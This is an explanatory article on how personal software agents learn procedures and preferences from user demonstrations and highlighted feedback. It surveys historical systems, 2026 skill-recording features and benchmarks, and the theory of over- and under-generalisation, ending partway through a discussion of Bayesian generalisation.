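# How personal agents learn from demonstrations and highlighted feedback, and what over-generalising does to trust

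## What is a personal agent that learns by example?

A personal agent is software that acts for one user and adapts to that user. It might sort the user's mail, arrange meetings or prepare expense claims. Some personal agents follow rules that the user writes, and others rely on knowledge that programmers built in. A personal agent that learns by example learns from what the user does. The user gives a *demonstration* by performing a task while the software watches or records, and the software then tries to do the same in similar cases.

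The agent may learn a procedure or a preference. A *procedure* is an ordered set of steps, with the conditions and inputs they depend on. For example, the steps for filing a claim might be to open the receipt, read the amount, enter it in the claim form, and attach the file. A *skill* is a procedure that the agent has saved in a form it can run again. In current products, a skill is usually a text file that the user can edit. A *preference* is what the user wants when several actions or results would be acceptable. An agent can get every step of booking a flight right and still pick a six o'clock departure that its user would never choose.

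A demonstration shows what the user did but not why. The user can convey some of the reason through *highlighted feedback*, which means marking the part or feature of an example or answer that matters, with or without explaining why it matters. For example, a user gives a demonstration when she books a hotel while the agent watches. If she then circles the free-cancellation line on the booking page, she gives highlighted feedback.

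### Why people teach by showing

Most people know their own routines but do not know how to program, so they cannot hand the repetition over to a computer, which is supposed to excel at it. In *Eager*, Cypher gives the example of his department deciding to meet every Monday. He has to go through his calendar week by week and paste the meeting into each one.

Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) thought plain-language instructions fell short as a way round this, because describing a task in words is often harder than doing it. In a user study they describe, one task was to put a heading above each entry in a bibliography, made of the first author's surname and the last two digits of the year. Anyone who reads bibliographies can pick out the surname at a glance, but a written rule for finding it is complicated. The surname is the capitalised word before the first comma, or before the colon if the work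 has only one author. The rule must also allow for "(ed)" after the name and include a lower-case "van" in front of it.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Cypher writes on his website that large language models have made his dream of programming by ordinary users come true. A user can now describe a routine in everyday sentences and get working code. But a user who relies on description alone still has to think of special cases such as "van" in advance, and Lieberman and Maulsby report that an agent is much easier to teach when it learns about such cases as they arise.

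In a chapter of the collection *Your Wish Is My Command*, McDaniel describes learning from demonstrations as a form of induction in which the computer infers general properties from specific examples, which are the user's main way of communicating with it. This inference is difficult because a single example fits many general properties.

### One taxi receipt

Suppose a user drags an emailed receipt from a taxi company into a folder called "Travel". An agent that has seen this once could learn to file email from that company, email from any taxi company, or all receipts. All three rules fit the demonstration, and they give different results only when new mail arrives.

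| New receipt | If the lesson is "that company" | If the lesson is "all taxis" | If the lesson is "all receipts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same taxi company | Files it under "Travel" | Files it under "Travel" | Files it under "Travel" |
| Another taxi company | Leaves it | Files it under "Travel" | Files it under "Travel" |
| Restaurant lunch | Leaves it | Leaves it | Files it under "Travel" |

Each reading depends on a different *feature*, a property of a situation or result that may matter to the user. Here the features are the sender, the kind of service and the kind of document. Many other features, such as the amount, the hour of the ride or whether it fell on a weekday, would each give another reading.

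The *scope* of a lesson is the set of situations to which the user means it to apply. Suppose she meant all taxis. An agent that puts the restaurant receipt in "Travel" has applied the lesson outside its scope, which is *over-generalisation*. An agent that leaves the other taxi company's receipt in the inbox has failed to apply the lesson inside its scope, which is *under-generalisation*. A consultant who only gets receipts on business trips may well want lunch in "Travel" too, in which case an agent that files only taxi receipts is under-generalising. An agent can't tell from the original receipt alone which scope the user intended.

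More examples help, but each one may leave several readings open. If the user files a second taxi company's receipt under "Travel", the agent can rule out the narrowest reading but not the other two. To rule out "all receipts", it needs to see her file a different kind of receipt, such as one for lunch, somewhere else. Highlighted feedback can be quicker. If she marks the word "taxi" on the first receipt, the agent has good reason to conclude that neither the company nor the document type determines the folder, though it still doesn't know whether train receipts belong there.

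### Programming by demonstration

Researchers ran into this problem long before any products had it. They called their field programming by demonstration, or programming by example, and aimed to let people create programs by carrying out a task on screen. In the foreword to *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection on the subject, the computer scientist Alan Kay traces the field from Dave Smith's Pygmalion, a 1970s system, through several projects by colleagues and students to Daniel Halbert's SmallStar and Henry Lieberman's Tinker.

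SmallStar dealt with scope by leaving it to the user. Halbert built it between 1980 and 1984 for his doctoral thesis, *Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984). It was a working simulation of the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons and windows, with programming by demonstration added. In a later chapter on SmallStar, he writes that he wanted to let users program the systems they used. SmallStar recorded the user's actions as a program and attached a "data description" sheet to the objects in it, where the user could state which object a step should use on later runs. Because the software did not guess, it could not guess wrong, but the user had to do the generalising.

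Other systems did guess. *Inducing Programs in a Direct-Manipulation Environment* (1988) describes one that learned drawing procedures from people with minimal training. It inferred the constraints implicit in their actions and gave immediate feedback so they could correct mistakes early. Cypher's Eager, which ran inside Apple's HyperCard, watched for repetition and offered to finish the sequence. Given the taxi receipt, a system like SmallStar would leave the user to say "all taxis", while one like Eager would wait for a pattern and then make a suggestion. Both approaches are still in use, often within one product.

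### The learning interface agents

Eager dealt with a repetitive job the user was in the middle of. Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok, at the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted software that learned a user's habits over weeks and months. They modelled it on a new human assistant, who is not very useful at first but gradually gets to know the boss. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) describes two of their prototypes, a "mail clerk" and a "calendar manager". They thought the approach was worth trying only under two conditions. The user's behaviour has to be repetitive, or there is nothing to learn, and it has to differ from one user to another, or a programmer might as well build the knowledge in.

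The method was simple enough to follow by hand. Each time the user acts, the agent stores the situation together with the action. For the mail clerk a situation is a list of features that the programmers chose: sender, recipient, copy list, keywords in the subject line, whether the user has read or answered the message. When a new message comes in, the agent measures its distance from every stored situation, feature by feature, and gives more weight to features whose values have gone together with a particular action in the past. If mail from one sender has nearly always ended up in one folder, the sender counts for a lot. The agent then looks at the closest few situations (five, say), picks the action that scores best among them, and works out how confident to be:

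confidence = (1 − (a/j) ÷ (b/k)) × (j + k)/N

Here a is the distance to the nearest stored situation with the predicted action, and j is the number of nearby situations that share that action; b and k are the same quantities for other actions; and N is the number of situations consulted. Suppose four of five nearby messages went to "Travel", the nearest at distance 0.2, and one went elsewhere, at distance 0.8. The confidence is (1 − 0.05/0.8) × 5/5, or about 0.94. A negative result counts as zero. When few stored situations are nearby, the last fraction is small and lowers the confidence, so a single taxi receipt would give the agent little confidence.

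The agent decides what to do by comparing its confidence with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold it makes a suggestion, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acts without asking and keeps a record for the user to inspect. The user sets both thresholds for each kind of action and can set them higher for actions that are hard to undo.

This design contains no rule about taxis. Maes and Kozierok saw this as an advantage, since the agent discards no information and can explain a suggestion by pointing to the earlier cases it resembles. It also means that the scope of a lesson is never written down. The scope is determined by the distances and weights, which depend on features that someone else picked. The mail clerk could distinguish between senders, but it had no feature for "taxi ride" unless the word was in the subject line.

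The agent learned from user feedback as well as by watching. Feedback could be indirect, when the user ignored a suggestion and did something else, or direct, when she told the agent not to repeat an action. The calendar manager also kept ratings of how important the user found particular people and topics. After a bad suggestion, it asked her which of those ratings, if any, had caused it. This is close to highlighted feedback, although the agent had to ask for it.

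The user could also make up examples to teach the agent. She might create a message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder, and the agent would treat every blank field as a wildcard. For the taxi receipt, this would teach the agent the narrowest reading, that anything from this company goes in "Travel". To cover all taxis, she would need an example for each company, because Maes and Kozierok's method required more than one example when several senders shared a folder. They did not settle how much weight the agent should give made-up examples relative to real ones.

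In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Maes added other agents as a source of learning. A new agent starts with no knowledge and can learn only what it has seen its own user do, so it may ask the agents of other users who have the same task. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes's article for general readers, a mail agent receives an unfamiliar message and learns from other agents that people usually read personal mail before mailing-list mail. MIT News reported that agents also learned which of their peers were good sources on which subjects. Borrowing speeds up learning, but the lesson comes from someone else's habits, so the agent has to make another guess about whether it applies to its own user.

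### Competence and trust

The 1994 article organised all this around two problems, which the Brandeis University lecture notes *Agents* set out. The first is *competence*, or how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help, what to help with and how. The second is *trust*, or how to make sure that the user feels comfortable delegating to the agent. Maes held that the older approaches did badly on both. Rules that users write themselves are only as good as the users' programming. An agent given its knowledge by an expert takes enormous work to build and does not change with its user, who may have little idea of its limits.

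Maes's answer to both problems was gradual learning. As the agent gets better, the user sees what it gets right and forms a picture of how it decides. "Trust has to be earned, and that always takes time," she said in a 1995 interview quoted in Elon University's database of predictions. Maes and Kozierok also took seriously a warning from Ben Shneiderman, a critic of agents, that people would feel they had lost control if an agent was sophisticated and autonomous from the first day.

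*Trust* is a user's willingness to rely on the agent, and it is well calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability. Comfort is a looser standard, because a user can be comfortable with an agent that misfiles a tenth of her receipts if she never opens the folder. *Sense of control* is the user's feeling that she decides what the agent does and can predict and change it.

The 1993 evidence covers only the agents' competence. Seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems with simulated users. All of them came to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. This is a good result because the thresholds are useless unless confidence tracks accuracy. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to be slower with real people, who are inconsistent, and they had only begun to test the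 calendar agent in their own office. It was reasonable to argue that gradual learning produces trust, but they had not measured whether it does, or whether that trust is well calibrated.

### Examples with hints

In another 1993 study, by Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander, people worked with what they took to be a software agent named Turvy, played by a researcher behind a screen. Lieberman and Maulsby build their 1996 article on this study. In the bibliography task, Turvy had to learn to recognise names and dates from scratch. Editing the 18 entries by hand took more than 110 mouse clicks, 70 key presses and 90 menu commands. With four entries serving as examples, Turvy did nearly all the editing on the other 14 and made four wrong predictions on average.

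The mistakes in the sample dialogue, a composite of two users' sessions, are all over-generalisations. The user types "88" for a work of 1988, and Turvy proposes "88" for the next entry as well. Turvy learns from a single-author entry to take the word before the colon, so it picks the second author when there are two. Later it selects "Lehn" and misses the "van". Asked to explain that correction, the user says that the two words make up the man's last name. This is correct, but Turvy can't use it because it has no concept of a last name. Turvy makes more progress when it highlights "van" and asks whether it should look for a lower-case word.

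From such exchanges Lieberman and Maulsby concluded that an agent should learn mainly from examples but also accept spoken or pointed hints, which draw its attention to the relevant features. They also concluded that an agent that is stuck should offer a guess and avoid asking why. Gil (1994) had argued similarly in *Trainable Software Agents* that an agent given only examples can generalise only with assumptions fixed in advance, so it should ask the user for those assumptions. Because a person played Turvy, the study is better evidence of how people teach than of what software of the time could learn. Cima, a program that implemented some of Turvy's abilities, had to choose among several interpretations of each hint.

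Lieberman and Maulsby also described Letizia, an agent that took no instruction. It watched its user browse the web and recommended pages. The user had little means of correcting it, which Lieberman and Maulsby thought tolerable because it only made suggestions, and a user can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. Users need better ways to correct an agent that moves receipts, sends mail or spends money. In 2026 the main AI companies shipped features that let users teach such agents by showing them a task.

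## How does a recorded demonstration become a procedure, and does it work on a changed task?

OpenAI released Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 in version 26.616 of the app for Codex, a coding agent it has extended to general computer use, according to the blog post *Record and Replay* (2026). The user starts a recording on a Mac, carries out a task such as filing an expense report or requesting time off, and stops the recording. Codex then writes a skill that the user can read and edit. According to Times of AI, each skill covers when to use it, which inputs it may need, the steps, and how to know that the task is finished. eesel AI's *OpenAI Codex record and replay, explained* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which recommends the feature for work that is repetitive, depends on the user's preferences, or is "easier to show than to describe in a prompt".

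Anthropic's Claude has a similar feature called Record a skill. Codex writes its skills in an open format, Agent Skills, which Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI also support. In principle, a user could teach a skill to one company's agent and use it with another's. Several research systems do the same job, and their designers have described each stage from the recording to the finished file.

### Playing back a recording

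The simplest use of a recording is to play it back. A macro clicks the same positions and types the same characters. If the user from the taxi example records herself entering a fare of £18 in a claim form, the macro will enter £18 for every ride. If the "Amount" box has moved, the macro will click whatever is now in its place. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) notes that such scripts fail when an update or a resized window moves a button, or when a pop-up gets in the way.

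A usable procedure has to describe its targets, so that an agent can find the "Amount" box wherever it is. It also has to leave blanks for whatever changes from one run to the next. SmallStar left much of this to the user, through its data description sheets. Current systems give the job to a language model, which usually has one recording to work from and perhaps a sentence or two about the task. For the taxi claim, a single step might go through these stages:

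| Stage | The same step |
|---|---|
| Raw log | Mouse press and release at (412, 630); press and release of "1"; press and release of "8" |
| Cleaned log | Click at (412, 630); type "18" |
| Interpreted action | Click the "Amount" box in the claim form and type the fare, "18" |
| Procedure | Enter the fare from the receipt in the "Amount" box and check that the form shows it |

### What the recorder captures

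Screen video alone is a poor starting point for a procedure. Li and colleagues could not use most online tutorials because the videos either omit the presenter's clicks and keystrokes or do not match them precisely to what was on screen. Their recorder takes a screenshot just before each action and logs the mouse and keyboard.

*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Singapore, takes a similar approach. Its recorder captures the full screen at 30 frames per second and logs every click, drag, scroll and key press, with the time and the name of the active window.

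A log entry such as "left click at (886, 1068)" records where the pointer was but not what was under it, and ShowUI-Aloha leaves a model to work that out from the picture. *Work2Skill* (2026), a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several partners, also records interface labels. It gets them from the accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen controls that operating systems maintain for screen readers and similar software. When the user clicks, the recorder looks up which controls are under the pointer and favours small, named, interactive ones. For example, one entry in a sample recording identifies the target as a push button named "Calendar".

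Some applications expose few useful labels. A menu may also close before the recorder can query it. The recorder then searches the accessibility events of the next few seconds for a plausible match, so a few labels in any recording may be wrong.

Work2Skill measured how much each kind of evidence contributes by removing one at a time and having GPT-5.5 write skills from the rest. With all the evidence available, the resulting skills led to full success on 31 of 64 tasks. Removing the still images, the interface labels or the key log lowered the full-success rate by 14 to 22 percentage points, and removing the key log caused the largest drop. That drop is slightly inflated, because removing the key log also removed the markings that the recorder had drawn on the images. The key log's usefulness is awkward for privacy, since a full log may contain passwords and private messages, and the recorder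 has it switched off by default.

### Cleaning the log

Typing "GITHUB" into a search box produces twelve log entries, a press and a release for each letter. A fast typist presses one key before releasing the previous one, so the entries are also out of order. ShowUI-Aloha merges them into a single typing action. It also joins a mouse press, movement and release into a drag, deletes the stray single click that comes before a double click, and applies backspaces so that the log holds the user's final text.

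Most of this cleaning is mechanical, but some of it requires judging what the user meant. Work2Skill instructs its model to leave out retries and idle actions unless they show how to recover from a problem. Suppose the user opens last month's claim, glances at it, and closes it before starting a new one. She may have opened the wrong file, or she may have been checking that she had not already claimed for the ride. The recording looks the same in both cases, and if the model treats the check as a mistake, the skill will lack a step she considers essential.

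### Working out what each action was

ShowUI-Aloha interprets the cleaned log one action at a time. For each action it prepares two pictures, one of the full screen and one zoomed in on the pointer, with a translucent red cross on the click or a red line along the drag. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, receives both pictures and a summary of up to three earlier steps. It returns four fields: what is on the screen, the likely reason for the action, the action in words, and the change that should follow. When the user clicks the search bar, for example, the model returns "search from the taskbar" as the likely reason and "the search panel opens" as the expected change. The software then removes any coordinates from the text.

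The reason in the second field is a guess from pictures. For a single click, the guess is usually safe, since few people click a search bar for any other purpose. But it doesn't explain larger choices, such as why the user put a receipt in one folder rather than another.

Work2Skill lets its model choose the order in which it inspects a recording. The model first reads the task description, then requests the images or stretches of video it needs. For a restaurant booking that took 156 seconds, GPT-5.5 looked at 22 images and sampled the video twice. It wrote a draft, reread it and revised it. A prompt that prescribed the order of inspection led to skills that scored about four points lower on a 100-point scale but were cheaper to produce.

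### Deciding what stays fixed

At this point the model has an accurate account of what the user did once. To turn it into a procedure, the model has to distinguish the details of the task from those specific to that occasion.

Work2Skill's instructions to the model are sensible. They tell it to keep formulas, thresholds, counts, selection rules and the order of steps. Names, dates, filenames and messages should become blanks when they are inputs, and stay as they are when they are constants. This leaves open how to tell an input from a constant. The model has the task description, its general knowledge, and a single example in which nothing varied. If the taxi receipt in the recording included no tip, then the fare and the total were both £18, and the recording can't settle which of them goes in the "Amount" box. (How a learner should choose between such readings is the subject of the next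 section.)

In the restaurant skill, the model gets most of these decisions right, but at least one is doubtful. The demonstrator had to book a restaurant, Cotogna, for an office party of ten next Friday. Before confirming the booking, they also had to find three other restaurants in the Scranton area as fallbacks and add the top two to the user's list of favourites. The skill turns the restaurant, the date, the party size and the note to the restaurant into inputs. It carries them from one search to the next and includes a warning that the website may reset them. It also excludes the first-choice restaurant from the fallbacks, a requirement the task only implied.

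The skill lists the area as an input at the top, but its description and later steps still refer to Scranton-area restaurants. If a user asked for the same thing in Boston, the agent would have to notice that Scranton was incidental. The skill also tells the agent to leave the website's default time alone, because the task named no hour. The user may want this, or she may simply not have cared about the time that evening.

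The finished file begins with a name and a description, which should cover what the skill does and when an agent should use it. The steps follow, with checks of the screen after the important ones. Work2Skill checks the file's format and confirms that the model read the task and reread its own draft, but it doesn't run the skill before saving it. So a mistake about which details stay the same from task to task will go unnoticed until someone reads the file or an agent acts on it.

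UI-Mate, a desktop agent from Tencent, groups the steps of a recording into named subtasks and lets the user revise them (*UI-Mate*, 2026). It stores the user's edits separately from the model's text, so that neither overwrites the other.

### Running it on a live screen

An agent that runs a procedure has to find each control again on a screen that may have changed. Li and colleagues explain why small errors matter so much here. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing a task is the product of the chances for the single steps:

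P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The everyday tasks in Work2Skill's collection averaged about 32 actions each. An agent that gets each action right 98% of the time would complete about 52% of them (0.98³²).

Instruction Agent follows the demonstration closely to try to keep every factor in that product high. It turns the recording into numbered instructions and carries them out in order. For each instruction, one model locates the target on the screen and another writes the code to click or type. A verifier then compares screenshots from before and after the step. If the step failed, a backtracker tries to restore the earlier screen, for instance by closing a pop-up, and the agent tries again. The agent completed 60% of its test tasks with both the verifier and the backtracker, 45% without the backtracker, and 40% without either.

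Sticking to the steps also preserves choices that the user never put into words. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who shops in Firefox because her passwords are stored there. An agent planning for itself tends to pick the most common route, and in another browser it would get stuck at the login page. But Instruction Agent has to treat every step as intentional, so it will use Firefox even if the user just happened to have it open that day.

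ShowUI-Aloha and UI-Mate follow the demonstration less strictly. In ShowUI-Aloha, a planning model sees the user's goal, the current screen and the recorded steps, and decides afresh what to do next. UI-Mate divides the demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal and a condition that the agent can check on the screen. The agent sees all the goals but only the current subtask's detailed steps, and moves on when the screen meets the condition. If the demonstration and the screen disagree, the agent is supposed to go by the screen.

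If the demonstrations used in training nearly always match the task, a model most easily learns to copy the next step without checking that it fits. The Tencent team therefore trained UI-Mate on a mixture of examples. In most, the demonstration fitted the screen. In some it fitted only partly, and in others it was unrelated to the task and the model had to ignore it. The team also removed minor steps, such as scrolling, from the training demonstrations so that the model could not simply copy even a perfect match.

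### Tests on the task the user showed

The most basic test is whether an agent does better on a task after being shown how to do it. Li and colleagues started from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, and found 130 that three leading open agents had all failed. They drew 20 of these at random and hired people to demonstrate them. Given one demonstration per task, Instruction Agent completed 12. Comparing this with the other agents' score of zero exaggerates its advantage, because the tasks were chosen from those the others had failed, but it still completed 12 tasks that none of them could.

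The Tencent team made a fairer comparison by running UI-Mate on the same tasks with and without a demonstration. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the rate of complete success from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 OSWorld tasks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%, although the team had picked tasks that UI-Mate found hard and a stronger agent could solve, which favours a large gain. The score fell on four of those 30 tasks. The demonstrations for the office tasks came from a stronger AI agent that had already completed them, and a person showing her own way of working would give a messier demonstration.

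A demonstration can show an agent where to make a change, as in one of the team's cases, where the task was to set which bullet a character fires in a simple game. Without the demonstration, UI-Mate chose the right file but attached it to one copy of the character in one level. The demonstration makes the change in the reusable template that every copy is made from. The two operations look almost identical on the screen, and the unaided agent treated the task as complete.

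*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested whether it matters how the steps are written down, using 85 Google Slides tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 was given identical actions in different layouts. The flat layout was a numbered list of clicks and keystrokes. The hierarchical layout grouped the same actions under subgoals such as "open text box tool". The model replied with commands to Google's programming interface, so the test measured its grasp of the procedure without depending on accurate clicking.

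For 43 of the tasks, the request was vague, such as adding contact information to a slide. The model succeeded on 76.7% of these with no demonstration, 86.0% with the flat list and 90.7% with the grouped one. Xing and colleagues recommend grouping based on these results, but the evidence that it works better than a flat list is weak. The two layouts differed by only two tasks out of 43, and the reported significance test compares grouping with no demonstration. Marking which values were inputs made no measurable difference, perhaps because the model could already identify them or because these tasks never required it to change them.

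In the other 42 tasks, the request specified exactly what to do, and the success rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% whether or not the model had a demonstration. So a demonstration helps by supplying what the request leaves out. This fits the advice in OpenAI's documentation and suggests that users gain little from recording tasks they can easily describe. The study does not show that the model learned anyone's taste, though. When the request was to make a title and subtitle consistent, the evaluator accepted any matching size and weight, including ones the demonstrator had not used.

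### Tests on a changed task

None of the tests so far would expose an agent that had merely memorised the demonstration. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues tested ShowUI-Aloha on 361 OSWorld tasks after a tester had demonstrated an altered version of each. For example, when the task was to copy all files with a certain ending while preserving their folder structure, the tester demonstrated copying one picture from one folder to another. ShowUI-Aloha completed 217 of the tasks, or 60.1%. Its success rate was highest in the Chrome browser, at 91.3%, and lowest on tasks that involved several applications, at 37.6%.

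That total is hard to interpret without knowing how the same system would have done without demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues list other agents' scores but warn that they are not directly comparable, since those agents had no demonstrations and were scored differently. A smaller experiment on 30 tasks gives better evidence, because they removed the demonstration and changed nothing else. Success dropped from 63.3% to 36.7%, or from 19 tasks to 11. The effect is large, but the sample is small and the model, GPT-4o, is much older than those in the Work2Skill tests.

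Work2Skill provides the most systematic comparison. It collected 350 demonstrations, 286 from OSWorld and 64 from MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal and office tasks, and discarded any that were incomplete or ended in the wrong state. Four models wrote skills from the recordings, then attempted the tasks with and without the skills. On the demonstrated tasks, skills raised every model's average score, by 4.7 to 10.5 points on MyPCBench and 3.1 to 7.5 points on OSWorld.

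For each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, the researchers then prepared a changed version in the same application. For example, a flight to New York on Friday night with a left-side seat became a flight to Philadelphia on Tuesday morning with a right-side seat. The models had to use the old skills without revising them. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model met every requirement.

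| Model | Demonstrated tasks, no skill | Demonstrated tasks, with skill | Changed tasks, no skill | Changed tasks, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4 | 20.3 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

With the skill, GPT-5.5 fully solved 31 of the demonstrated tasks and 30 of the changed ones. Its gain from the skill shrank from 25 points to 9 because, without the skill, it solved 15 of the demonstrated tasks and 24 of the changed ones. By this strict count, the changed tasks were easier for GPT-5.5 to begin with, so the skill had less to add. On the average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, its gain went from 10.5 points to 8.3. For Opus 4.8, the skill added slightly more full successes on the changed tasks than on the originals. With only 64 tasks, each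 worth about 1.6 points, differences of this size are weak evidence, but there is no sign that the skills stopped working when the details changed.

How far this holds depends on what changed. In the flight example, the new details fit into blanks that any competent skill would have. Other changes altered the rule itself. An investment task changed from finding the three largest positions to finding the two smallest. In a tax program, the original task was to bring an unfinished return to the review step, and the changed task was to inspect an old return without altering anything. A skill for the first task is only loosely relevant to the second, and an agent that followed it closely might edit a return it should have left alone. The average over 64 tasks does not show whether the skill helped or hurt in such cases. The models were prompted to treat skills as advice and the user's request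 as authoritative, which may have prevented some harm.

Guidance from a demonstration can also make a capable model perform worse. Work2Skill tested the same models with the output of two other methods, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, which turns recordings into written tutorials. On the demonstrated MyPCBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 81.5 without guidance and 79.3 with the text from ShowUI-Aloha, and its full successes dropped from 27 to 22. On the changed tasks, its score fell from 83.3 to 82.7 with ShowUI-Aloha and to 81.4 with Demo2Tutorial. Most of these drops are small, and the comparison puts ShowUI-Aloha at a disadvantage because Work2Skill kept only its list of actions and left out its planner and the other three fields. The result is still relevant to simple recorders, which would give an agent only such a list.

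The restaurant task suggests that one reason the Work2Skill file works better is that it states what must be true before the agent may confirm the booking, whereas a list of clicks leaves the agent to infer it. GPT-5.5 scored 100 out of 100 with the Work2Skill file. With either of the rival texts it scored 55, because it booked the table but did not properly inspect the three alternatives or save two of them.

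The model that writes the skill also matters. GPT-5.5 averaged 74.7 with no skill, 75.8 with skills written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and 85.3 with skills it wrote itself. So the recording limits how much an agent can learn from it, and a weak model may recover only a little of that.

The Tencent team was more cautious about changed tasks. They paired 45 office tasks with human recordings of related ones, where the people, values and starting conditions differed, but left the full evaluation for later. In a trial on ten of the tasks, demonstrations helped on balance once the team had repeated the relevant part of the recording to match the number of items in the new task. A person who watches a colleague update three customer records will update all five on her own list without being told, but here the researchers had to make that adjustment themselves. Even with it, the results were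 too unstable for them to report a figure.

### When the skill should not run

In all of these experiments, someone had already decided that the demonstration was relevant. Instruction Agent received a recording of the task it was about to do. Work2Skill's models received the file for each task and kept it when the task changed. In the UI-Mate application, the user picks a workflow from her library and attaches it by hand. UI-Mate's training included irrelevant demonstrations, but its reported tests did not, so there is no figure for how often it correctly ignores them.

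Each time its user asks for something, a personal agent with a folder of skills has to decide whether to use one, unless she chooses the skill herself. It relies almost entirely on the description at the top of each file, which a model wrote after seeing one example. The description of the restaurant skill mentions a booking, fallback restaurants and favourites. If the user later asks for a table for two at Cotogna, the agent might open that file because it concerns the same website and restaurant, and then add two restaurants she has never heard of to her favourites. This would be over-generalisation even if the agent carried out every step correctly. If the agent doesn't open the file when she asks for a party booking in slightly different words, it under-generalises, and she has to explain everything again.

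Work2Skill's scores would not reflect either mistake. To measure them, a researcher would have to put the restaurant skill in a folder with many others, mix requests that call for it with requests that only resemble those, and count how often the agent opens the wrong file. Until someone does this, the best-supported claim is that recorded skills help on a changed task in the same application when the agent is given the right skill.

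## How far should an agent generalise from a few examples?

The user who dragged one taxi receipt into "Travel" may have meant that company, all taxis or all receipts, among other things. Suppose ten more receipts arrive. Each either belongs in "Travel" or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort them, all consistent with what she did. One of the ten is for a restaurant lunch, and half of the 1,024 ways put it in "Travel". If she then files one of the other nine, 512 ways remain, and half of those put the lunch in "Travel" too. However many receipts she files, the remaining ways are split evenly on any receipt she hasn't filed, so the examples alone give the agent no reason to favour either answer.

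An agent can generalise only if it favours some rules before it sees any examples. Machine-learning researchers call this preference a bias, which is a neutral term in their field. Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk agent was biased towards treating messages alike when they matched on the features its programmers had picked. Other learners exclude some rules, or start by giving every rule a probability.

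### Version spaces

A programmer can limit which rules a learner considers by fixing the language they are written in. The *version space* is the set of rules in that language that fit every example so far. The learner can keep track of this set by storing only the most specific and most general rules, since the rest lie between them.

Of the three taxi rules, "that company" is the most specific and "all receipts" is the most general. The agent can rule out the first when the user files a second taxi company's receipt in "Travel", and the last when the user files a lunch receipt elsewhere, which leaves "all taxis". Until it has seen both examples, the remaining rules give different results for some new receipts, and the agent has to choose whether to act, ask or leave those receipts alone.

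Lau and Weld (1999), in *Programming by Demonstration*, applied this idea to repetitive tasks in an email program. They thought hand-made patterns made Eager and similar systems brittle, so they built two learners from general-purpose methods instead.

The simpler one, TGenvs, keeps only the specific end of the version space. It records each pass through a repeated task as a row of a table, with a column for each action and its details. It keeps the values that match across rows and replaces the rest with wildcards. Suppose the user opens message 1, from Dan, copies the subject line and pastes it into File 1, then does the same with message 2, from Tessa. The message number and sender differ, so they become wildcards. After these two passes, TGenvs generalises the task to copying every message's subject line into File 1.

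It learns this fast because its language can express so little. If she puts Dan's subject lines in File 1 and everyone else's in File 2, the file column differs between rows and becomes a wildcard as well. The procedure then saves every message to every file. This is over-generalisation, and more examples can't fix it, because the language has no way to write "if the sender is Dan".

TGenfoil, the second learner, can include such conditions in its rules. It treats each individual action as an example and builds rules that predict the next one. Each rule starts with no conditions. TGenfoil keeps adding whichever condition best separates the actions the rule should predict from those it shouldn't, until the rule makes no wrong predictions on the recording. The user never supplies counterexamples, so if she saved a message to File 1, TGenfoil treats everything else she could have done at that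 moment as a counterexample.

| Task | Actions TGenvs needed | Actions TGenfoil needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every subject line into one file | 6 | 9 |
| Copy Dan's subject lines into one file and all others into another | Cannot learn it | 12 |
| Forward Dan's messages to Tessa and skip the rest | Cannot learn it | 9 |

Conditions required only three extra actions, but the number needed depended heavily on how Lau and Weld described the email program to the learner. For the first task, TGenfoil needed 9 actions with their preferred vocabulary and 30 when they removed two redundant terms, one for the previous command and one for the current message. When they put all the details of an action into a single large relation, it still hadn't learned the task after 99 actions.

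The vocabulary also limits which rules a learner can find. In the TGenvs example, Lau and Weld recorded each message's sender but not its length or date, so the learner could not have found a rule about dates. They acknowledge that either learner would go wrong if the user added an irrelevant action or swapped two steps, and they tested only three tidy tasks, without any users. Their results clearly show the trade-off between expressiveness and the number of examples needed, but not how well either learner would work on a real mailbox.

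### Weighing the rules that remain

A version space separates the possible rules from the impossible ones but doesn't rank them. Bayesian generalisation does. Each rule starts with a *prior*, the probability that the user means it before she has shown anything. The examples turn this into a *posterior*, the probability afterwards:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × (1/size)ⁿ

Here size is the number of cases the rule covers and n is the number of examples. A rule that leaves out any of the examples gets zero. The factor (1/size)ⁿ is the chance of picking exactly those examples at random from the cases the rule covers. It favours rules that cover fewer cases, and does so more strongly with each example. Cognitive scientists call this the *size principle*.

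Suppose the user's mail holds 10 receipts from the one taxi company, 40 from all taxi companies (including those 10) and 200 receipts in all. Suppose the priors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, because people file by kind of expense more often than by company. After one receipt, the three products are 0.2/10 = 0.02, 0.5/40 = 0.0125 and 0.3/200 = 0.0015. Dividing each by their sum, 0.034, gives the second row of this table.

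| What the user has filed under "Travel" | "That company" | "All taxis" | "All receipts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One receipt | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
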